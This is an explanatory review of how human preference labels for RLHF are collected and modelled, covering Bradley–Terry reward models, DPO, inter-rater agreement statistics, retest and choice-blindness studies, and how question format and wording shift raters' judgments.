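# Annotator disagreement and inconsistent preferences in human feedback data

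## How human preferences become training data

Annotator disagreement occurs when people judge the same pair of a language model's responses differently. Inconsistent preferences are a broader problem. One person may change their judgment on another day or when the wording changes, and a group's combined preferences can be circular, with response A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Both problems affect how chatbots behave because developers train chatbots partly on these judgments.

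A preference pair consists of a prompt, two candidate responses and a label recording which response a rater preferred. Research papers also call raters annotators, labelers or crowdworkers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a large collection of these pairs to change a model's behavior. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that RLHF treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. Much of the research on disagreement tests how far that assumption holds.

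### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Developers first train a language model to continue existing text plausibly, but that alone does not make its replies useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three further steps that OpenAI used to produce InstructGPT and that became the standard recipe. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then compared responses from the model, and the team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any response a score meant to predict how much people would prefer it. Finally, the team trained the language model to write responses that score well.

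*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) quotes a pair of responses to a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words. The other answers in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste.

Projects collect comparisons in different ways. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), raters held conversations with Anthropic's models. At every turn, they saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one, which then continued the conversation. They also marked how strong their preference was. The team dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. InstructGPT's raters instead ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so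 a ranking of nine yields 36.

Most of the detail in raters' judgments is gone by the time training starts. Ratings of "slightly better" and "far better" both become a row with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. When several raters have judged the same pair, developers usually combine their labels first, most often by majority vote.

The reward model is a language model whose last layer puts out a single number. Write r(x, A) for its score for response A to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices:

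P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If the short necklace answer scores one point more than the long one, the formula predicts that a rater will choose it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of two gives 88% and a gap of three gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores would not change it. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and developers cannot compare scores across prompts.

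To fit the scores, developers minimize a loss summed over all pairs. For one pair it is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

When the short answer scores one point higher, each label favoring it adds 0.31 to the loss, and each label favoring the long answer adds 1.31. Suppose three out of four raters chose the short answer and all four labels go into training. The loss for that pair is then smallest when σ of the score gap equals 3/4, which happens at a gap of ln 3, about 1.1. The same gap would fit four people who each waver and choose the short answer three times in four, so Bradley–Terry scores can't be used to distinguish a divided group from a group of undecided people.

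The scores can predict raters' choices quite accurately. Bai and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities closely matched raters' actual choices for reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

In the final step the language model becomes the policy, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximize

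average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the policy before this step, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The penalty keeps the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. In the ideal case, the best policy π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). For the necklace pair with a reward gap of one point, this multiplies the odds of the short answer over the long one by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. A 73% preference under the reward model can therefore become a near certainty after training. Halpern and colleagues warn that policy optimization can magnify small errors in the pooling of labels in the same way.

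Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves that formula for the reward. The result is β times the logarithm of π/π_ref, plus a term that cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*). DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model.

### Human labels beside other training signals

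Post-training no longer relies on human preferences alone. For mathematics and programming, developers can reward a correct final answer or a passed test. They can also construct preference pairs by rule. For example, to teach instruction following, a developer can sample one response to "describe the ocean, in all lowercase" and another to the same prompt without the lowercase condition, then label the lowercase response as preferred. In AI feedback, a language model called an LLM judge replaces the human rater, sometimes grading against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

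In *Lecture 8* of a post-training course that cites events of 2026, Lambert reserves human preferences for questions with no right answer, such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. In practice, human raters also compare answers on technical subjects. About a third of the more than 40,000 comparisons in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) concern science, engineering or code, and the raters were hired for their relevant degrees or work experience. Wang, Zeng and colleagues also observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, although these companies had the strongest models and could have used them instead. One reason may be that human labels are more accurate. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) found that human raters agreed with domain experts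 about 70% of the time and AI raters about 64%, though the models they tested are now two years old.

The Bradley–Terry reward model also remains in use. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) describes RLHF as the predominant way to fit chat models to human preferences, and Bradley–Terry as the most common choice for training the reward models. There is no public figure for how much of a leading model's training relies on human labels in 2026. Lambert calls preference data collection the most opaque part of post-training. He estimates that a typical contract with a labeling vendor costs around $500,000, and says that much of the first batches is thrown away.

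Replacing the human rater with an AI judge and a list of principles does not remove human disagreement, because people still have to write the list. Halpern and colleagues note that such a list is the product of combining people's views. The newer methods do change the mix of questions left to human raters. If automatic rewards handle the tasks with checkable answers, a growing share of the human labels will concern questions on which careful people can disagree.

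### Datasets with more than one opinion

Studying disagreement requires data that show which annotator gave each label, and most preference data do not. Bai and colleagues collected the best-known early public set, HH-RLHF, which has about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Each label comes from the person who was holding the conversation, so there is no second judgment to compare it with. At one stage, about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data.

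MultiPref has four labels for every pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it contains 10,461 pairs on 5,323 prompts, and its official labels come from a majority vote. About 26% of the individual labels are ties after very long texts are excluded. HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, uses scores instead of direct comparisons. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three raters score each response on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness, and published 10,681 prompts with two responses each.

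Two datasets collect preferences from a wider range of people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They held 8,011 conversations, many about values or controversial subjects, with 21 models and rated the responses on a slider from 1 to 100. The participants wrote their own prompts, so two people seldom judged the same text. Meta's Community Alignment dataset holds 233,319 comparisons by raters in five countries, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) deliberately varied the responses because ordinary sampling had produced sets too alike for raters to express some preferences. On average, only 15% of ordinary sets of four contained a response that leaned toward traditional values, compared with 60%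 when the prompt asked the model for four responses representing diverse values.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) is the smallest of these collections and has by far the most ratings per item. It asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The participants rated requests to a model rather than pairs of responses, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference pairs.

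### Measuring agreement

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs:

| | Rater 2 chose A | Rater 2 chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chose A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater 1 chose B | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Suppose two annotators compare the same 100 pairs of responses, and each prefers response A in 60 of them. They both choose A in 45 pairs and both choose B in 25, so they agree on 70% of pairs, but some of that agreement is due to chance. Two people who picked A at random 60% of the time would be expected to both pick A in 36% of pairs and both pick B in 16%, for a total of 52%. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement and divides the result by the largest possible improvement over chance: (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means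 no more agreement than chance. For graded scales, researchers often use a quadratic-weighted kappa, which counts a four-step disagreement sixteen times as much as a one-step disagreement.

In early RLHF work from 2022, InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and members of a second group, who had supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered these rates quite high for such a complex task. The same year, Anthropic measured agreement between its researchers and its raters, rather than among the raters, and found a rate of about 63%, which Bai and colleagues called poor. That figure is based on about 320 comparisons, which the team suspected were an unlucky sample. If labels are split evenly between the two options, 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.45 and 63% to a kappa of 0.26.

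Later papers report similar agreement rates. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reported 61.65% agreement when raters gave one overall verdict, and 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety when they judged the two separately. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, agreement averaged 67.0% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across task types. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the *HREF* result, because all sixteen raters had degrees and had passed a test that required them to judge at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly.

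Recent kappas are far higher, but much of the increase comes from discarding labels. For helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, the weighted kappa started at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines for difficult cases, removed raters who often disagreed with others and kept only the three closest labels for each item. Dropping the items on which raters still differed widely raised it to 0.791, by which point about half the labels were gone. HelpSteer3-Preference reaches 0.890 after similar treatment. When Zhang and colleagues restored the discarded HelpSteer2 labels and looked at preferences between the paired responses, they got a kappa of 0.389; for MultiPref it was 0.268. These values are not exactly comparable with the earlier HelpSteer2 ones, which concern scores for single responses, but the filtered figures clearly do not describe how often people agree. In the full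 data, raters preferred opposite responses on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs on which every rater's preference was slight.

An agreement rate also does not show how disagreement is distributed across pairs. A rate of 72.6% would result if raters split 84 to 16 on every pair, or if they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. The first pattern suggests a stable minority, while the second suggests that many pairs contain two responses of about equal quality.

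### What a split label can mean

If two raters choose the long answer to the necklace question and two choose the short one, the record contains two labels for each answer but not why the raters disagreed. Some may have made a mistake. Bai and colleagues did not expect their raters to check facts, and the raters often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Or the responses may be so close, or a rater's preference so weak, that the same person might choose differently tomorrow.

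Raters may disagree because the task is ambiguous. One prompt in HelpSteer2 is "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a database program. One response describes the server's virtues in the first person, and the other displays a command line and waits for input. Raters who disagree here may want the same thing from a model and differ only in how they interpret the request. Raters may also differ in taste or values. Some people like a brief answer about necklaces. One grieving user may want words of faith while another finds them unwelcome, and rereading the prompt won't settle which response is better for everyone. Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreements they examined to ambiguity or taste rather than error.

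The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. A developer can correct a mistake, rewrite an ambiguous prompt, or collect more labels to average out an unstable judgment. When raters differ in taste, more labels only give a more precise measure of how they are divided. Developers often do not separate these causes. Wang and colleagues, for example, removed comparisons with large disagreements from HelpSteer3-Preference, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important, although these are different problems.

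A single label from each rater is not enough to determine why raters disagree. Fact-checking exposes some mistakes, and clarifying the prompt shows whether ambiguity caused the disagreement. A lasting difference in taste should reappear when the same people judge similar pairs. Testing whether a rater's judgment is stable requires showing them the same pair again.

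## When the same rater gives different answers

Training a model on a rater's choice makes most sense if the rater would choose the same way again. Social scientists have long known that people often don't. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their earlier answers. Many of them seemed to have answered without having an opinion, which researchers call giving a non-attitude. People do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and results can shift dramatically when the survey offers "don't know" as an option.

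Other raters have relevant views but no ready-made answer. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that preferences are often constructed, meaning that people form them while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. A rater who likes both brevity and thoroughness may choose the short answer about necklaces after an hour of reading long responses, then choose the long one the next morning. Both choices reflect something the rater cares about, but neither reveals a settled ranking.

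In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that both problems affect RLHF. They think developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before debating how to combine them. They expect the problems to be worst when raters judge ambiguous or value-laden responses. Raters probably do have stable preferences when one response is plainly better.

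Repeating a question is the simplest check. Suppose a rater chooses response A with probability p each time they see a pair, independently of their earlier choices. They will give the same answer twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

A rater who guesses between two responses (p = 0.5) repeats their answer half the time. At p = 0.8 the repeat rate is 68%, and at p = 0.95 it is about 90%. A low repeat rate means that one label is a poor guide to what the rater would choose next time, but the cause is unclear. The rater may have guessed, formed a different preference on the spot, misread the text or changed their mind. A high repeat rate doesn't guarantee good labels either. Raters may remember their earlier answer, and someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" will answer consistently even if the developer meant something else.

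### Direct retests

RLHF projects rarely show raters the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, is an exception. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. A model wrote one response with access to the person's stored memories and the other without. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

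The researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences, so near-identical responses are unlikely to explain the result. But participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may be preferences that became ties rather than reversals. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but the sample is so small that it could easily be due to chance. The researchers still took the gap seriously enough to test their reward model only on the strong preferences.

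Leaving ties aside, a repeat rate of 68% would follow if raters chose their favorite with probability 0.8 on every pair, or if they had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and guessed on the rest. In either case, two people with the same tastes would agree only 68% of the time. That is close to the agreement rates between raters in early RLHF work, such as 72.6% for InstructGPT. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but some, perhaps much, of the apparent disagreement between raters may come from each rater's own inconsistency.

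Larger retests come from medical ethics. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given facts such as the years of life each would gain and how long each had waited. In the larger of their two experiments, participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients and facts in shuffled order. On three easy comparisons, the 52 people in the analysis chose their usual patient at least 99% of the time. On three comparisons that divided the group, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Someone who picks one patient 86% of the time will give the same answer to a repeated question about 76% of the time. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer.

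Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when some facts favored one patient and some favored the other. To look for real changes of mind, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then checked how often each person's models made the same predictions. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, which should not happen if people were only wavering at random, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12).

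Some participants came to rely more on the fact they cared about most. They may have worked out what they thought, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. A developer would want to keep the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second, but can't tell which it is from the choices alone. The exact rates may not carry over to chatbot feedback, since comparing a few facts about two patients differs from comparing two passages of prose.

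### Inconsistent scores in existing datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgments in two datasets collected by other teams, PRISM and PluriHarms. They used an embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and the researchers set the cutoff at 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody scored the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, roughly one standard deviation of the differences in a rater's scores. By this measure, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

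Much of this is not inconsistency in the ordinary sense, because raters are supposed to give different scores to different responses. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 PRISM pairs, but the responses were identical in only 65. The result also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. A robustness check in the paper's appendix uses the same 0.9 cutoff but covers 43,933 PRISM pairs, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent. PRISM's participants scored up to four responses to each opening prompt, so this larger pool probably contains many pairs of different responses to the same prompt.

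The 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts, each scored by 90 to 100 people, and four of the seven pairs differ in meaning. In one of them, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps about its students. The dataset includes such differences by design, because Li and colleagues generated the prompts by rewriting each seed prompt at eleven levels of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to score the more harmful prompt higher, and in their appendix they count a gap of more than 15 points in that direction as consistent. About 106 of the 240 observations counted as inconsistent in their headline figure meet this criterion.

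The other three pairs make the same request in different words, which is a fairer test. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 observations. One rater gave 100 to a prompt asking how to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a prompt asking how to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The researchers consider these requests identical, but the raters as a group scored the first higher, by 79.6 to 64.7. Some raters may have seen a real difference, since maximizing power output can sound like an engineer's ordinary job. Nobody scored the same wording twice, so it is unknown how much the scores would have changed if the wording had stayed the same.

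Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey on wording, but it adds little evidence. Fifteen people scored two pairs of equivalent prompts, and the average score shifted by 17.7 points between wordings. Only one of the two shifts was statistically significant. Two people (about 13%) moved by 15 points or more on at least one pair, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average shift.

The most persuasive evidence is a set of 44 exact repeats in PRISM, in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by hand:

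| Category | Cases | Why they chose it | Example and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | No plausible basis for a preference | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | Several reasonable ways to judge the response | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | Signs of confusion or careless reading | A response that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
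| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A question of values, with moderate scores | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 |

These cases show that some raters gave the same text very different scores when they rated it more than once. They do not show how common this is, because the researchers selected them for their large gaps. To estimate how often it happens, researchers would also have to count the exact repeats that received similar scores.

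The repeats were not controlled retests either. Kirk and colleagues had PRISM's participants rate responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" that hid the number, so participants could not aim for their previous score. Participants also saw each response beside others, so the same plain greeting might score lower next to a warmer one than next to a broken one.

The categories depend on the researchers' judgment. They called a case a non-attitude when they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries fell into this category, largely because of how they defined it. The researchers acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores. A distracted rater can also produce the same scores.

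### Removing inconsistent raters

The paper's most consequential claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. "Inconsistent" here refers to a rater's scores across different prompts on one theme, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater, the researchers divided the variation in scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A high ratio could reflect carelessness or careful judgment, since PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts of varying severity. A strict rater who gives every self-harm prompt a 90 but varies on other themes would count as highly consistent on self-harm.

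Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent ratings tend to be permissive, so the inconsistency will not cancel out like random noise. But removing permissive raters raises the average score and moves some borderline prompts above the threshold whether or not those raters were wrong, and the ratio doesn't show who was right.

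The flipped labels come from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict on each prompt, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper does not show how these counts lead to 18.6%, but they add up to 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%, so the reported figure may combine them. If so, filtering out the less consistent half flips only 17 labels, or 11%. Removing half the raters at random would probably flip some labels too, because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering would produce a better reward model.

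### Failing to notice a swapped choice

Psychologists also test how firmly people hold a preference by secretly replacing their choice with the option they rejected and seeing whether they object. Failing to notice is called choice blindness. In a well-known experiment with photographs of faces, people missed 87% of the swaps.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when a preference they gave on RLHF data is reversed. Fifty people each chose the better response in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After half of these choices, they had to explain their decision on a page that showed only one response. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Participants pointed out the error in only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

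In one trial, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a response about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Participants who missed a swap may still have had a reason for their original choice, and might make the same choice again if shown both responses. They had just read two unfamiliar texts and then saw one of them alone, so they may have forgotten which one they chose or trusted the website over their own memory. 34.5% of the explanations matched the response the participant had originally chosen, compared with 21% that matched the swapped one. Most of the rest were too vague to match either. Some people also noticed a swap without objecting. When Wu counted answers to a final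 questionnaire as well, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

The experiment therefore does not estimate how many RLHF labels are wrong. In ordinary data collection, nobody swaps the responses, and the platform records the choice as soon as the rater makes it. Wu did not show participants the same pairs again to test whether they would repeat their choices, and the paper leaves this to future work. Participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, barely better than chance, but that figure measures agreement between different people rather than each person's consistency.

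The experiment does undermine the use of written explanations to check whether a preference is real. People gave reasons for choices they had not made, and these explanations were no shorter than those for choices they had made and took no less time to write. The earlier research on faces also supports Slovic's view that people construct preferences as they go. After a swap, people's later choices tended to favor the face they wrongly believed they had picked.

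### Inattention and random noise

Inattention probably explains some of these cases, such as the score of 47 for a response that only repeated the prompt, but it does not fit the kidney experiments well. Boerstler and colleagues discarded every session in which a participant failed an attention check. They also asked people to confirm each choice, and people went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so slips of the mouse are an unlikely cause. On the comparisons that divided the group, participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 on one comparison. Careless clicking should produce the opposite pattern. Haste may still matter for some people, since Keswani and colleagues found relatively short response times in the group whose choices were least stable by both of their measures.

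The idea that changed answers are random noise around a real preference has better support. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will change their answers more often when two options have similar scores. Boerstler and colleagues used the model to estimate how much each participant cared about each fact, then calculated scores for the patients in the repeated comparisons. On the comparisons that divided the group, people changed their answers most when the two scores were close, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between stability and the size of the gap. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on labels from such a weak preference is defensible. Developers could also estimate how reliable each rater is and how difficult each item is.

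Ghafouri and colleagues object that even a richer noise model would treat a guess and a choice between two good reasons as the same kind of error. They would discard the guess, but where a rater wavers between good reasons, they would improve the question. If both cases produce each answer half the time, the distinction doesn't help predict what the rater will choose on the same pair. It matters more when something irrelevant pushes many raters in the same direction. If most raters react to an alarming word, for instance, the labels will be biased in that direction, and collecting more labels will not cancel the error.

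Random wavering largely averages out over many judgments. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people react to advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human ratings into random halves and estimated the preferred ad placements from each half. The reliability across halves was 0.975 when the ads were labeled and 0.966 when they were not. But both halves used the same interface and wording, so a bias shared by most raters would appear in both and leave the reliability high.

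Averages also do little to help a model learn one person's preferences. Keswani and colleagues trained such models on each participant's kidney choices. One type, based on Bradley–Terry scores, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

Measuring stability directly would not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5% to 8% of each rater's items be repeats, with at least 20 other items in between and 15 to 20 repeats per rater. For a job with 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Twenty repeats are enough to identify most raters who guess, but not to rank the others. A rater who gives the same answer 80% of the time in the long run could easily score between 60% and 95%. But across all raters, the 500 repeats would be enough to estimate the overall rate of consistent answers to within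 about four percentage points.

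## How the format and wording of the question change the answer

A rater can answer a question the same way every time and still give a different answer when the question takes another form. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied this effect in 1971 by showing people pairs of gambles with nearly equal average payoffs. For example, one gamble might offer a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People often chose the safer gamble but asked a higher price to give up the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants (73%) did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safer gamble, probably because naming a price draws attention to the dollar amounts, while choosing draws attention to the odds. Results like these led to Slovic's theory of constructed preferences.

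Wording alone can have a similar effect. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one program was described as saving 200 people for certain and the other as having a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain program. When the certain program was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. Psychologists call it a framing effect when presentation changes people's judgment but the substance stays the same.

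### Scores and direct choices

Developers can ask raters to score responses one at a time or to choose between two. If raters had fixed preferences, the response with the higher score would also win the direct choice. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen crowdworkers scored the responses from 1 to 7, and thirteen others picked the better response in each pair or called the two equal. The researchers combined three workers' answers per item and compared the preference implied by the scores with the direct choice:

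| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Scores and choices favored the same response | 27.3% |
| Equal in both formats | 13.3% |
| Equal scores, but the choice favored one response | 27.5% |
| Different scores, but the choice was "equal" | 17.5% |
| Scores and choices favored opposite responses | 14.2% |

The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58%, but its tables show that figure is for GPT-3.5, the AI rater.) Only 14.2% of pairs were reversals. The other mismatches involved a tie in one format, and giving two responses the same score on a seven-point scale hardly contradicts preferring one of them. About 80% of responses scored above 4, so raters must have given the same score to many pairs of responses that differed somewhat in quality.

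When both formats produced a winner, it was the same response 66% of the time. That is within the range of agreement between raters who all use one format, which was about 62% to 77% in the RLHF projects described earlier. Different people gave the scores and the choices, so some of the mismatch must come from ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues did not measure how often two groups using the same format would disagree, so the effect of the format is unknown.

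The researchers asked some workers to explain their answers. In one example, people choosing between two responses liked the denser one and found the other dull, while people scoring the responses separately gave the dense one a lower score. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with scorers favoring dense responses and choosers favoring accuracy. People may well attend to different qualities in the two formats, but these explanations do not establish which ones.

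The evaluation format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses. Human evaluators compared these picks, and ordinary Alpaca responses, with responses from an OpenAI model. When the evaluators chose the better response directly, ordinary Alpaca responses won 33.9% of the time, the score-trained model's picks 39.2% and the choice-trained model's picks 45.1%. When they scored the responses instead, the improvement over ordinary Alpaca was 5 percentage points for the score-trained model and 4.3 for the choice-trained model. A developer would therefore conclude that training on choices worked much better if the evaluators chose directly, but would see almost no difference if they gave scores.

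Newer comparisons suggest that scores and choices mostly agree, but that choices reveal smaller differences. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), NVIDIA collected direct preferences for response pairs that already had helpfulness scores on a five-point scale. The preferences had a 0.90 correlation with the score differences, though NVIDIA had removed many conflicting scores from HelpSteer2, which probably raised the correlation. When two responses had the same score, raters consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

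The best-controlled comparison of choices and scores used paintings rather than text. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in both formats, with five experts for each of three types of painting. The researchers ranked the paintings from each expert's judgments and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for scores. Agreement was higher for choices in 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and quality judged, and the difference tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception. Choices still produced more agreement when the researchers equalized the number of judgments.

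Experts can agree more when they compare two paintings than when they rate each one, partly because people use scales differently. A strict expert may give a 3 to a painting that a generous expert gives a 4, but both can say which of two paintings is better. Higher agreement does not prove that the choices are more accurate, because experts who share a bias will also agree.

AI judges have the same problem. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found widespread inconsistency between scores and direct choices in every model it tested, especially on difficult material.

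### Rewording the question and training the rater

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people choose the way a preference model assumes they do, whereas most work on inconsistent answers tries to build a better model of how people choose. Their participants watched two short paths of a vehicle through a grid and said which they preferred. Each move subtracted one point, a coin added one point and reaching the goal added 50.

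There are at least two sensible ways to compare such paths. One is to add up the points earned along each path, called the partial return. The other is to ask how far each move fell short of the best available move. This shortfall, called regret, is

regret = sum over moves of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V*(s) is the total reward obtainable from position s with perfect play, and Q*(s, a) is the total reward obtainable by making move a and then playing perfectly. A detour to collect a coin may have a higher partial return than a path straight to the goal, but also higher regret. Applying an algorithm designed for one kind of comparison to answers based on the other will produce wrong inferences.

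The researchers tried three interventions: displaying each path's partial return or regret, training people to calculate one of them, and changing only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage people to consider partial return, or which path reflected better decision-making, to encourage them to consider regret. Everyone had learned the same point values, so differences in their answers should reflect how they compared the paths rather than what they were trying to achieve.

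| Intervention | People per group | Aiming at partial return | Aiming at regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | 39–43 | Clear shift in choices, better learned reward | Clear shift, better learned reward |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Clear shift, worse learned reward | Clear shift, better learned reward |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Clear shift, better learned reward | No shift, better learned reward |
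| Changing the question | 9 | Small shift, better learned reward | No significant shift, better learned reward |

Displaying the figures worked, but it requires knowing the correct rewards in advance, in which case there would be no need to ask people. Training is more practical. The regret training did not carry over, and the researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out.

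Rewording a question takes almost no effort, but its effects were small and hard to predict. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where a path would probably lead, but it significantly shifted their choices toward regret instead. The apparent gains in learned rewards are also tentative, because the researchers judged them from performance curves without a statistical test.

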